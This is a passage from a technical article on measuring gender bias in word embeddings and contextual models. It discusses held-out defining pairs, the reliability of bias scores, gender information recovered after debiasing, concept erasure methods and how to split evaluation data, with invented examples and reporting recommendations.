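A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If half of all the verdicts are "male", two pairs would agree by chance 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 means they agree about 73% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often switching from one pair to another moved an occupation's score by at least one standard deviation.

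| Score | Agreement on direction (kappa) | Switches that moved the score by at least one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in cosines | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood score | 0.29 | 71% |

With the first two scores, all ten pairs gave the same direction for only about a quarter of the occupations. With RIPA, *surgeon* leans male when scored on *she*–*he* and female when scored on *woman*–*man*. Switching from *man*–*woman* to *king*–*queen* reversed the RIPA direction for 91 of the 320 occupations, although Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected the two pairs to give much the same result.

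The percentages in the last column probably overstate the problem. Two unrelated numbers drawn from the same normal distribution differ by more than one standard deviation only 48% of the time, so 66% to 71% is surprisingly high for scores that are supposed to measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation from about 48,000 common words, and scores for occupations may vary more than scores for words such as *table*.

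The disagreement on direction is consistent with the cosines between the ten pair differences, which averaged 0.5, compared with 0.00 for randomly chosen words. In the simple model from earlier, where each pair difference is a shared gender vector plus its own noise, the cosine is 1/(1 + s²), so 0.5 corresponds to s² = 1, the value in most of the earlier tables.

The model also predicts how often the pairs would agree about a word whose vector points in a random direction. These are the author's calculations:

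- Two pair differences with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. They give opposite signs for 60/180 of all directions, so they agree 67% of the time.
- Each of the word's ten scores is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the pair, and with s² = 1 both parts have the same distribution. All ten scores are positive only if the shared part with its sign reversed is the smallest of eleven such numbers, which has a probability of 1/11. The same holds for ten negative scores, so all ten agree 2/11, or 18%, of the time.

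The real figures of roughly 73% and 25% are only a little higher. For a typical occupation, the bias that all the pairs share is therefore not much larger than the variation specific to individual pairs. Many of these occupations probably have scores close to zero, where a change of sign means little. Still, a tester who relies on a single held-out pair can easily misjudge the bias of any one word.

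**No pair is best on every test.** Zhang and colleagues compared each pair with its capitalised form, such as *She*–*He*. They also checked whether the pairs gave the expected gender for 26 animal words, such as *hen* and *rooster*, and for 58 trait words, such as *assertive* and *compassionate*, that a 1974 questionnaire classed as desirable in men or in women. The table gives kappa for the difference in cosines.

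| Pair | Agreement with its capitalised form | Correct gender of animals | Expected gender of traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| she–he | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| her–his | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| woman–man | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Mary–John | 0.32 | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| herself–himself | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| daughter–son | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| mother–father | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| gal–guy | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
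| girl–boy | 0.49 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| female–male | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A tester who held out *mother*–*father* would detect stereotypes about character that they would miss almost entirely with *woman*–*man*. The result for *gal*–*guy* may be so low because *Guy* is also a first name.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that neutral opposites such as *she*–*he* and *man*–*woman* are the most robust pairs, though even these vary. Debiasing methods nearly always train on these pairs, so the pairs left for testing are likely to be less reliable, which makes held-out scores noisier.

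### Different lists for the same concept

The problem remains with several words at once if the lists differ in kind. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 papers on measuring bias. They trained embeddings on New York Times articles, Wikipedia articles and two sets of book reviews, with 20 embeddings per collection, each on a resampled version of the text. This let them distinguish the effect of the words from chance variation in the documents.

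In one test, they imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviewers of history and biography. They measured how close six published lists of female words, each with 8 to 23 words, were to a set of unpleasant words. They found no clear difference between the two genres with some lists and a large difference with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list. One list consisted of stereotyped occupations, such as *nanny* and *receptionist*, so some disagreement was to be expected. The lists gave similar results for the romance reviews but widely varying results for history and biography, so a list can be reliable in one embedding and unreliable in another.

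Antoniak and Mimno also shuffled the ten pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues, so that *herself* was matched with *man* and *woman* with *his*. The first principal component explained far more variation than the others with the original pairs, but no single component stood out after shuffling. For words about social class, though, the first component explained more variation with shuffled pairs than with natural ones such as *richest*–*poorest*. A high share of explained variation therefore does not prove that the pairs are well chosen.

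Their last test used artificial lists, each made of a random word and its four nearest neighbours. The more similar two lists were, the less variation the first component explained (a correlation of −0.67).

Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, using code they wrote from scratch. They confirmed most of the results, including the disagreement among the female lists and the effect of shuffling. The link between similarity and explained variation also appeared in the Wikipedia and New York Times embeddings, but it was nearly absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews.

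Ambiguous words can make some languages harder to test than others. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the choice of pairs affected results more for a Dutch gender direction than for an English one. Dutch *zij*, for example, means both "she" and "they". The study recommends checking pairs for ambiguity and then looking at the words at each end of the resulting direction. In Dutch these included the words for *bridesmaid* and *commander*, as one would expect of a gender direction. A tester can check held-out pairs the same way before computing any score.

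### Why averages over many pairs look more consistent

Du, Fang and Nguyen reached a more favourable conclusion in a later study, *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021). They used 23 pairs and the same three scores as Zhang and colleagues. They trained word2vec and GloVe embeddings on Wikipedia and two Reddit forums, 32 times for each combination of algorithm and corpus, changing only the random seed.

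To see whether the pairs agreed, they computed Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the questions in a psychological test measure the same thing. Here each pair plays the role of a question. For m pairs,

α = m/(m − 1) · (1 − (σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / σ_X²)

where σᵢ² is the variance of the words' scores on pair i and σ_X² is the variance of their total scores over all pairs. If the pairs are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances and alpha is 0. Alpha was mostly at least 0.7, which researchers usually consider acceptable, so Du and colleagues concluded that scores are generally consistent across pairs.

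This is compatible with the disagreement Zhang and colleagues found, because alpha describes the combined score from all the pairs and rises with the number of pairs. If all m pairs have the same variance and an average correlation of r, then α = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r). The table shows the author's calculations.

| Number of pairs | Alpha if r = 0.1 | Alpha if r = 0.3 | Alpha if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
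| 5 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 23 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.1 is enough to pass the threshold, but five pairs with the same correlation would fall far short. An acceptable alpha for a long list therefore does not mean a handful of held-out pairs would give a reliable score. The 23 pairs also include closely related ones, such as *boy*–*girl* and *boys*–*girls*, which raise alpha without adding much information.

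Constant differences between pairs also don't affect alpha. If *woman*–*man* shifted every score by the same amount towards female, alpha would not change, but the score for *surgeon* could still switch from male to female.

Retraining was less of a concern, since most pairs had a consistency above 0.6 across the 32 training runs, where 1 is perfect. Singular pairs were more consistent than plural ones, which is a reason to prefer *boy*–*girl* over *boys*–*girls* when the test can include only one of them. However, the three scores often disagreed, so a result from one may not hold for another.

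Bansal and colleagues state that InBias showed "very low variance" when they changed the pairs used to find the gender subspace. This seems to conflict with the studies above, but several explanations are possible.

They changed the training pairs but, as far as their description shows, not the scoring pairs, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed the scoring pairs. Little can therefore be inferred about one result from the other. Testing how reliable a held-out score is requires varying the held-out pairs.

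InBias is also an average over about 100 neutral words and all the held-out pairs. If one choice of pairs raises the score for *surgeon* and lowers it for *teacher*, the average may barely change.

Finally, a variance can look small just because the scores are small. In Hindi, InBias fell from 0.015 to 0.008. If different training pairs gave results with a standard deviation of 0.003, the variance would be only 0.000009, but the standard deviation would be 43% of the improvement.

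It is still surprising that Bansal and colleagues' statement includes cases where the subspace came from a small random subset of pairs, such as *he*–*she*. In the simple model with s² = 1, ten training pairs remove 83% of the squared length of the average difference of ten held-out pairs, whereas one training pair removes 45%. InBias should therefore have changed noticeably, unless the pairs in their embeddings were much more alike than those in Google News. Without published figures, readers cannot tell whether they were.

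### An example with five held-out pairs

The following invented example uses five held-out pairs. Each score is InBias computed with that pair alone, so lower is better.

| Held-out pair | Before debiasing | After debiasing | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gentlemen–ladies | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| grandpa–grandma | 0.045 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| nephew–niece | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| king–queen | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
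| dudes–gals | 0.060 | 0.070 | −0.010 |
| Average | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.018 |

The average score falls by 36%. The improvements have a standard deviation of 0.016, which gives a standard error of 0.016/√5 = 0.007. The 95% confidence interval for the average improvement runs from −0.002 to 0.038, so the data are consistent both with no effect and with removing three quarters of the bias.

Leaving out one pair at a time shows where the uncertainty comes from. Without *dudes*–*gals*, the reduction is 53% and the interval narrows to between 0.018 and 0.032. Without *gentlemen*–*ladies*, the reduction is only 30%. Some speakers use *dudes* for women too, which may be a good reason to exclude *dudes*–*gals*, but the tester should have done so before computing the scores. A tester who excludes it afterwards should publish both results.

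The confidence interval is only a rough guide because it assumes the five pairs are a random sample, which is the assumption in dispute. A simpler check is to count how many pairs improved. If each pair were equally likely to improve or worsen, at least four of five would improve 19% of the time. All five would move in the same direction, for better or worse, 6% of the time, so even five out of five is weak evidence, and no result from five pairs can reach the usual 5% threshold by this test. Bansal and colleagues had five held-out pairs in Telugu.

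If new pairs varied as much as these, the tester would need about 13 to estimate the improvement to within 0.01. Repeating the split hundreds of times is no substitute, because it adds no new pairs.

Reporting intervals is another way to show uncertainty, since a single number can make a small difference look large. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) simulated word lists without any bias by drawing all the cosines from the same distribution. One unusual sample had a WEAT effect size of 1.27. The interval for the difference between the two groups of words in average distance was 0.005 to 0.061 for one set of attributes and included zero for the other. The effect size looked large because WEAT averages the cosines for each word first and then divides by the spread of those averages, which is smaller than the spread of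 the cosines.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak add that about 38% of their simulated samples had an effect size at least as extreme. This is hard to reconcile with their design, because with the 16 independent words they describe, chance should produce such a value less than 1% of the time. Their practical advice does not depend on the 38% figure. They recommend longer lists, a comparison with neutral control words, and intervals for individual words as well as for the whole list.

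A mixed model can estimate an average effect across many words and pairs while allowing each one to deviate from it. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) used one to measure gender bias in language models, with separate deviations for each trait word and each test sentence pattern. For held-out pairs, the model could estimate the average effect of debiasing and include a deviation for each neutral word and each pair. However, five pairs are too few to estimate precisely how much the effect varies from pair to pair.

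### What to report

According to *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), the field has no standard for the evidence a bias measure needs. For a score on held-out pairs, readers need at least the following:

- every training pair and held-out pair, with exact spelling and capitalisation, and the reason for choosing them
- any other word lists the method used, after removal of the held-out words
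- the number of splits, and how the tester grouped or stratified the pairs
- the score on the held-out pairs before debiasing as well as after
- the score for each held-out pair, or at least the standard deviation and the result of leaving out one pair at a time
- the exact formula for the score, including whether the tester took absolute values before or after averaging.

The scores before and after debiasing have to come from the same held-out pairs. In the example, a final score of 0.032 is a 36% improvement from 0.050, but it would be no improvement if the held-out pairs had started at 0.032. The results of Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez do not include this starting score.

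With 20 pairs, the score for each pair fits in one small table, and readers can compute any other summary from it. If the tester repeats the split, they should report the spread across splits separately from the spread across pairs, because the spread across splits can be small even when the spread across pairs is large.

Antoniak and Mimno similarly ask researchers to trace where a word list came from, compare it with alternatives, and publish it in full instead of leaving it inside a program. When they collected their 178 lists, they could not find the complete list for one paper, and for several others they could not tell which list belonged to which experiment. Their own study also left out some settings, which van der Togt and colleagues had to request by email. They also tried three minimum word frequencies because the information they had was inconsistent. Publishing the code along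 with the lists would have avoided most of this work.

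## Gender bias that no set of defining pairs detects

A debiasing method can make neutral words equally close to both halves of every defining pair but leave stereotypes in the distances between the neutral words themselves. For example, *nurse* may be as close to *he* as to *she* and still be much closer to *receptionist* than to *engineer*. A test on held-out pairs reveals whether neutral words are still closer to one half of a new pair than to the other. It does not measure the distances between neutral words, so even a perfect score cannot rule out these stereotypes.

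### An embedding in which every pair scores zero

In an invented three-dimensional embedding, the two words of every defining pair are mirror images, (a, y, z) and (−a, y, z). Every pair difference then lies along the first coordinate, and held-out pairs give the same gender direction as training pairs. Linear projection sets the first coordinate of each occupation to zero:

| Word | Before projection | After projection |
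|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) | (0, 0.6, 0.3) |
| *receptionist* | (0.3, 0.6, −0.2) | (0, 0.6, −0.2) |
| *engineer* | (−0.4, −0.6, 0.3) | (0, −0.6, 0.3) |
| *mechanic* | (−0.3, −0.6, −0.2) | (0, −0.6, −0.2) |

Each occupation is now equally close to both words of every pair. Direct bias, InBias and every WEAT association are 0, whichever pairs the tester holds out. But debiasing has only lowered the cosine between *nurse* and *receptionist* from 0.77 to 0.71 and raised the cosine between *nurse* and *engineer* from −0.70 to −0.60. Clustering the four words into two groups by similarity gives the same stereotyped groups before and after debiasing.

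The reason is that two words' similarity depends only slightly on their gender components. If b is the gender direction and has length 1, then

u · v = (u · b)(v · b) + u′ · v′

where u′ and v′ are the projected vectors. Projection deletes only the first term. For two occupations with the average gender component in the Google News embedding, 0.08, the deleted term is only 0.0064, which is usually too small to change which words are neighbours. Even two words with a component of 0.3 lose only 0.09.

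### Recovering gender from neutral words

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that real embeddings behave much like this example. They tested the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe, which reserves one coordinate for gender. They compared these with the Google News embedding before debiasing and an ordinary GloVe embedding trained on the same text as GN-GloVe.

They chose and labelled the test words as follows:

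1. Take the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases, and drop any that contain capitals, digits or punctuation or are longer than 20 characters.
2. Drop the words that the debiasing method itself lists as gendered. This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.
3. Measure each remaining word's component along *he* minus *she* in the embedding without debiasing.
4. Label the words with the largest components as male-biased or female-biased, and keep these labels when testing the debiased vectors.

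The labels have to come from the original embedding because debiasing removes the components that define them.

The first test used the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words. A clustering program divided the 1,000 vectors into two groups without access to the gender labels, and Gonen and Goldberg checked how well the groups matched those labels. After debiasing, *nurse* may no longer be closer to explicitly female words, but it can still be close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. The second test therefore measured the correlation between a word's original bias and the gender labels of its nearest neighbours, for the vocabulary in general and for occupations alone.

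The third test used the 5,000 most biased words, half biased toward each gender. A classifier that can draw curved boundaries (a support vector machine with a radial kernel) was trained on 1,000 of these words and then predicted the gender labels of the other 4,000.

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose cluster matches their label | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
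| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender, vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows, so most of the information about gender survived both methods. Clustering worked less well on GN-GloVe but the classifier worked better on it, so which method left more of this information depends on the test. Gonen and Goldberg do not state whether they kept GN-GloVe's gender coordinate. If they did, the classifier could have predicted gender directly from that coordinate.

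They also ran three WEAT comparisons with first names as the gendered words, because hard debiasing handles words such as *girl* and *brother* well. Male names were still more strongly associated with careers, mathematics and science, with p-values below 0.05 in all six cases. This test concerns the first kind of failure, because hard debiasing did not learn from any of the names except *John*, which is in a defining pair. The p-values show that an association remained but not how strong it was.

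### How splitting neutral words differs from splitting pairs

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier test and a test on held-out pairs both use new words, but the words are new to different programs. Held-out pairs are new to the debiasing method, which keeps leakage from making its score too good. The 4,000 test words were new to the classifier, but the debiasing method had already processed all 5,000 words. If the classifier had memorised the test words, its accuracy would be too high, and the debiasing would look worse than it was. The two splits prevent opposite errors, so a tester who wants to detect both kinds of failure needs both splits.

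Related words are a problem here too. Gonen and Goldberg drew the 1,000 training words at random and do not mention grouping related forms. A singular may therefore have been in the training set and its plural in the test set, which would make the classifier's task easier. Keeping such forms in the same set would give a fairer estimate of how much gender information a classifier can recover from unfamiliar words.

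### Stereotypes or shared topics

The clusters may partly reflect the words' topics. The male-biased words included *rookie*, *journeyman*, *training_camp*, *teammates* and *knee_surgery*, which are typical of sports reporting. These words would probably have similar vectors even if newspapers covered men's and women's sport equally. The female-biased words included *bra* and *breastfeeding*, which are not stereotypes in the usual sense, and *mums*, which is gendered by definition but was missing from the lists of gendered words. The 92.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that 92.5% of stereotypes remained after debiasing.

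A control experiment could show how much topics contribute to the clustering. A tester could take the 500 words at each end of an unrelated direction, such as *river* minus *pencil*, remove that direction, and check whether the words still cluster by the end they came from. If they did so as well as the gender-biased words do, the result for gender would mainly reflect a general property of embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg compared embeddings with and without debiasing but did not include such a control.

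The results for occupations are less open to this objection because all the words concern jobs. Hard debiasing reduced the correlation from 0.747 to 0.606. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in the neighbours' gender that the original bias accounts for, which fell from 56% to 37%. Debiasing clearly weakened the relationship for these words, but about two thirds of it remained.

Gonen and Goldberg pointed out that topics can also lead to discrimination. Suppose a company trains a program to screen job applications on past decisions that favoured men. The program may learn to favour applications with typically male vocabulary, even without any explicitly gendered words, and similar vectors would help it extend this preference to words it was not trained on. This risk does not depend on why the words are close together. The classifier test measures whether a program could recover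 gender but does not establish whether a given program will use it.

### What the proof of debiasing says about clusters

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection removes bias relative to the pairs that define the subspace. As a possible explanation for the clusters, they noted that a handful of pairs does not cover every aspect of gender, so debiasing with those pairs may leave traces of it.

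This is probably part of the explanation for the clusters. For example, the difference between *waiter* and *waitress* may include something specific to service jobs, and removing it could weaken a cluster of such jobs. If failure on new pairs fully explained the clusters, adding pairs should make them disappear. But more pairs would not help in the invented embedding, where all pairs have the same difference and the clusters lie along another coordinate.

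A tester could separate the two causes by debiasing with 5, 10, 20 and 40 pairs, each time measuring bias on the same held-out pairs and repeating the clustering. If the clusters weakened as the held-out score improved, missing pairs would be a likely cause. If the held-out score stopped improving while the clusters remained, the gender information would lie in relations that the pairs do not capture.

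The two sides also define bias differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider a word unbiased if it is equally associated with both words of each pair. Gonen and Goldberg test whether words that leaned toward the same gender before debiasing still resemble each other afterward. An embedding can be unbiased by the first definition and still heavily biased by the second, so their results do not contradict each other. Which definition matters more depends on the application. The first matters more for a program that only compares job titles with *he* and *she*, while the second matters more for a classifier trained on complete word vectors, which can use everything the vectors contain.

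### Nonlinear methods that learn from pairs

Linear projection removes straight directions, so a more flexible method might also remove the clusters. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested this in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*. They replaced principal component analysis with a version that can find curved patterns. It maps the word vectors into a space with more dimensions, finds the main gender directions there, and removes them.

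Vargas and Cotterell tried five nonlinear mappings and combinations of them. These gave about the same results as linear debiasing on WEAT, occupational stereotyping, and the indirect bias that Gonen and Goldberg had studied. They concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias in word embeddings.

The nonlinear method still learned gender from defining pairs, so the result shows only that these pairs contain little information about gender that a linear method misses. It doesn't show that a nonlinear method would also fail if it learned from the neutral words themselves.

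### Erasing gender with thousands of labelled words

Newer methods, such as concept erasure, learn from neutral words. Concept erasure changes vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen label, such as gender. Its developers usually test it by training a new classifier on the changed vectors, much as Gonen and Goldberg did.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tested several methods on GloVe vectors. They used 21,996 words that *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) had selected from the 150,000 most frequent. Each word is labeled male-biased, female-biased or neutral according to its component along a gender direction computed from gendered pairs.

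One of the methods, LEACE, is linear. It gives all three groups of words the same average vector, after which a standard linear classifier does no better than guessing. A nonlinear classifier may still tell the groups apart. Suppose that half of the male-biased words are at −1 along some axis, the other half are at +1, and all female-biased words are at 0. Both groups average 0, but the words' distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly.

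Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors, not just the average, as similar as possible across the groups. The best version applies LEACE first. The user chooses how many of the 300 dimensions to keep. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network trained to recover gender, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the correlation between word-vector similarity and human similarity ratings, which shows how useful the vectors still are.

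| Method | Dimensions kept | Accuracy, two labels | Accuracy, three labels | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 298 | 96.3% | 81.1% | 0.69 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 250 | 80.6% | 60.2% | 0.68 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 200 | 65.2% | 45.4% | 0.64 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 125 | 51.8% | 36.3% | 0.64 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 25 | 50.1% | 34.2% | 0.49 |
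| Guessing | Not applicable | 50% | 33.3% | Not applicable |

Linear erasure thus left gender almost fully recoverable, even though it was fitted on thousands of words instead of ten pairs. The classifier's accuracy fell close to chance only after 175 of the 300 dimensions were removed. The loss of usefulness was moderate at that point but much larger when only 25 dimensions remained.

Saillenfest and Lemberger fitted the erasure on 10,777 words and set aside 30% of the list, about 6,600 words, for testing. They do not explicitly say that the accuracies come from the test words, but such a set is normally used this way. The labels for all the words, including the test words, come from the same gender direction. The low accuracy therefore shows that the classifier could not recover gender as defined by that direction, but labels based on other pairs might give a different result.

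*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also reports tests on GloVe vectors of a method designed to remove a label completely while losing as little other information as possible. The method hid gender better than LEACE and several nonlinear alternatives, although the paper gives the results only as a chart. As printed, the algorithm takes the complete set of words and their labels as input, so its success may not carry over to new words.

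A classifier's low accuracy at recovering gender may only mean that the classifier is weak. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained several nonlinear classifiers on language models' vectors for whole texts and reported the highest accuracy. After the best of the earlier erasure methods had been applied, the classifiers could still recover gender from vectors for biographies with an accuracy 8 or 14 percentage points above chance, depending on whether the language model had been adapted to the task.

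Their own method brought the accuracy close to chance but also removed much of the information about people's occupations. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) preserved more of this information in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. When gender was predicted with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, a classifier identified the correct occupation for about 74% of biographies, compared with 56% to 61% after the method of Akbari and colleagues. Simai and colleagues also proved that erasure is complete under ideal conditions, but they note that training may not reach those conditions. Neither study tested GloVe vectors, so LEOPARD's result for word embeddings still needs to be checked with other classifiers.

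### From embedding scores to applications

Even a reliable bias score for an embedding may not predict how a program that uses the embedding will treat people. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) found that WEAT scores usually did not correlate with bias in applications. Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that the tests had measured different stereotypes, such as school subjects in one and occupations in the other. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, they measured how closely WEAT scores and bias in applications are related.

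They created 45 embeddings with varying amounts of bias. For some, they deleted stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences from the training text. For others, they moved selected words closer together or further apart. They then trained programs on the embeddings for two tasks:

- **Resolving pronouns.** The program decides which person a pronoun refers to, for example whether *he* means the physician or the secretary. The bias score is its performance on stereotyped sentences minus its performance on the same kind of sentence with the genders swapped.
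- **Detecting hate speech.** The bias score is the difference in performance between tweets about men and tweets about women.

The table shows the range of rank correlations between WEAT and these bias scores, across word2vec and fastText embeddings and several measures of performance. A correlation of 1 means WEAT ranks the embeddings in the same order as the application's bias scores do.

| Application | WEAT with words from the application's test data | WEAT with standard word lists |
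|---|---|---|
| Resolving pronouns | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Detecting hate speech | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

WEAT predicted bias in resolving pronouns very well when it used the same occupations and pronouns as the application's test, but hardly at all when it used other gendered stereotypes. For hate speech, using the same words as the test did not help much. Katô and Miyao suggest that whether a tweet is hateful depends on more than its individual words.

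The high correlations have a limitation that resembles leakage. Katô and Miyao varied the bias by changing the embeddings with an expanded version of the word list they later used for WEAT, so the same words were used to change the embeddings, score them and test the application. The result shows that WEAT can predict an application's behaviour on words whose embeddings have been changed, but it doesn't show that a score on held-out pairs would do so. For pronouns, *he*–*she* may even be a better predictor than a held-out pair such as *uncle*–*aunt*, because the application itself uses *he* and *she*.

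A good WEAT score also did not guarantee fair behaviour. At a score of 0, the program still performed about 0.1 better on stereotyped sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against using WEAT instead of testing the application.

Classifiers trained to recover gender can also miss bias. Saillenfest and Lemberger applied their method to biographies and trained a program to predict people's occupations. With 50 dimensions left, a classifier recovered gender with 54.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% from guessing. But the typical difference between men and women in how often the program predicted their occupation correctly only fell from 0.156 to 0.082. The difference can persist because men's and women's vectors can look alike overall and still differ within a single occupation. The program's accuracy at predicting occupations also fell, from 79.5% to 54.1%. Bansal and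 colleagues likewise found that better InBias scores on held-out pairs did not reliably come with smaller gaps of this kind.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that bias in a model carries over to tasks when the same measure is used for both. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) measured how strongly eight models associated Chilean surnames with high social status and how much the surnames affected the models' decisions about applicants. The correlation was 0.20, which Abdullah X calls imprecise. With only eight models, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the study can't establish whether the two are related.

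### Tests to run alongside held-out pairs

Three kinds of test cover what held-out pairs miss:

| Test | What it adds | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear classifiers that predict the gender label of neutral words | Whether the vectors still contain information about gender | A stronger classifier might succeed |
| Clusters and nearest neighbours of neutral words | Whether stereotypes still shape the main similarities between words | Weaker patterns may remain |
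| A test of the application itself | Whether the program treats people differently | Other applications may behave differently |

For the classifier test, the labels should come from the original embedding and, if possible, from a gender direction based on held-out pairs. Otherwise, the test may only check whether the method has hidden the direction it was built from. If the debiasing method learns from neutral words, as LEOPARD does, the test words must be new to both the method and the classifier. The tester should also repeat the experiment with an unrelated direction to see how much of the result comes from topics. The evaluation also needs a measure of usefulness, such as correlation with human similarity ratings, because replacing every vector with random numbers would defeat any classifier.

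Which test should come first depends on who is testing. A developer who knows how a company will use the embedding should start by testing the application, because its behaviour is what affects people. Researchers who publish an embedding for general use cannot test every application, so the classifier test is their most useful addition to held-out pairs.

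## Held-out words in contextual language models

A static embedding has one vector per word, so holding out a defining pair removes two vectors. The language model BERT (2018) and its successors compute a new vector each time a word occurs. *King* can therefore have hundreds of vectors, and the tester must decide whether to split the data by sentence, word or pair.

Randomly dividing the sentences is the easiest option, but it puts the same words in both the training and test sets. A word's vectors are usually similar across sentences, so a classifier trained to predict gender can learn that vectors like those of *king* are male and vectors like those of *queen* are female. It will do well on new sentences containing these words even if nothing it has learned applies to *uncle* and *aunt*.

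The held-out words almost certainly appeared in the language model's training data. This isn't leakage in the sense used here, as long as no debiasing step, including estimating the gender direction, uses them.

### Two pairs in sixteen sentences

In an invented example, *king*, *queen*, *uncle* and *aunt* each occur in four sentences. Their average vectors have three coordinates, and each sentence shifts the numbers slightly:

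| Word | Royalty or family | Difference specific to *king*–*queen* | Difference specific to *uncle*–*aunt* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *king* | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| *queen* | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| *uncle* | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| *aunt* | −3 | 0 | −1 |

The two pair differences are at right angles, so the vectors contain no shared gender direction. A simple classifier averages the male and female training vectors separately, then assigns each test vector to the nearer average. The last column of the next table shows the results of the same test after adding a fourth coordinate for gender, which is 1 for both male words and −1 for both female words.

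| Split | Training data | Test data | Accuracy without shared gender | Accuracy with shared gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sentence | Three sentences for each word | The fourth sentence for each word | 100% | 100% |
| By word | *king*, *aunt* | *queen*, *uncle* | 0% | 0% |
| By pair | *king*–*queen* | *uncle*–*aunt* | About 50% | 100% |

Only the split by pair shows whether the vectors contain a gender direction that applies to new words. With the split by sentence, the classifier succeeds by recognising the four words. With the split by word, it learns that royalty is male and family is female, so it gets every test word wrong.

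The score of 0% is extreme because there are only two pairs. With dozens of pairs, the topics largely cancel out, but a training word still pulls its held-out partner towards the wrong gender. Splitting by word can therefore make a gender direction look worse than it is.

Even when word pairs are split between training and test sets, information about held-out words can leak through the context. In "the king and queen waved", BERT computes the vector for *king* partly from *queen*. A tester who holds out *king*–*queen* should therefore also drop training sentences that contain either word. Pronouns cause a different problem. In "the king raised his hand", the classifier may detect *his* rather than anything about *king*. Short templates such as "This is the king" avoid both problems but are less varied than real text.

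Testers can also hold out larger units. Each choice answers a different question:

| Held out | Question the test answers |
|---|---|
| Sentences | Does the result apply to the same words in new sentences? |
| Words | Does it apply to new words, whose partners may have been in the training data? |
| Pairs, grouped with related pairs | Does it apply to new gendered words in general? |
| A language | Does it carry over to another language? |
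| A benchmark | Does it survive a change of sentences, task and definition of bias? |

### A Dutch model tested by word

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books to find out when information about gender appears during training. At each stage, they collected up to 200 occurrences of each gendered word and trained a linear support vector machine to separate the vectors of male words from those of female words. They used the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the gender direction.

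The article mentions 60 defining pairs, but its table of sampled words lists 31, which supplied 9,968 vectors. Klein and colleagues left out the ambiguous *zij* ("she" or "they") and *haar* ("her" or "hair").

They used five-fold cross-validation grouped by word, which kept all occurrences of *koningin* ("queen") on the same side of each split but did not ensure that *koning* ("king") was on that side too. If the 62 words were divided at random into five nearly equal groups, about 25 of the 31 pairs (81%) would be separated, by the author's calculation. As in the invented example, separating partners would tend to lower the accuracy on held-out words.

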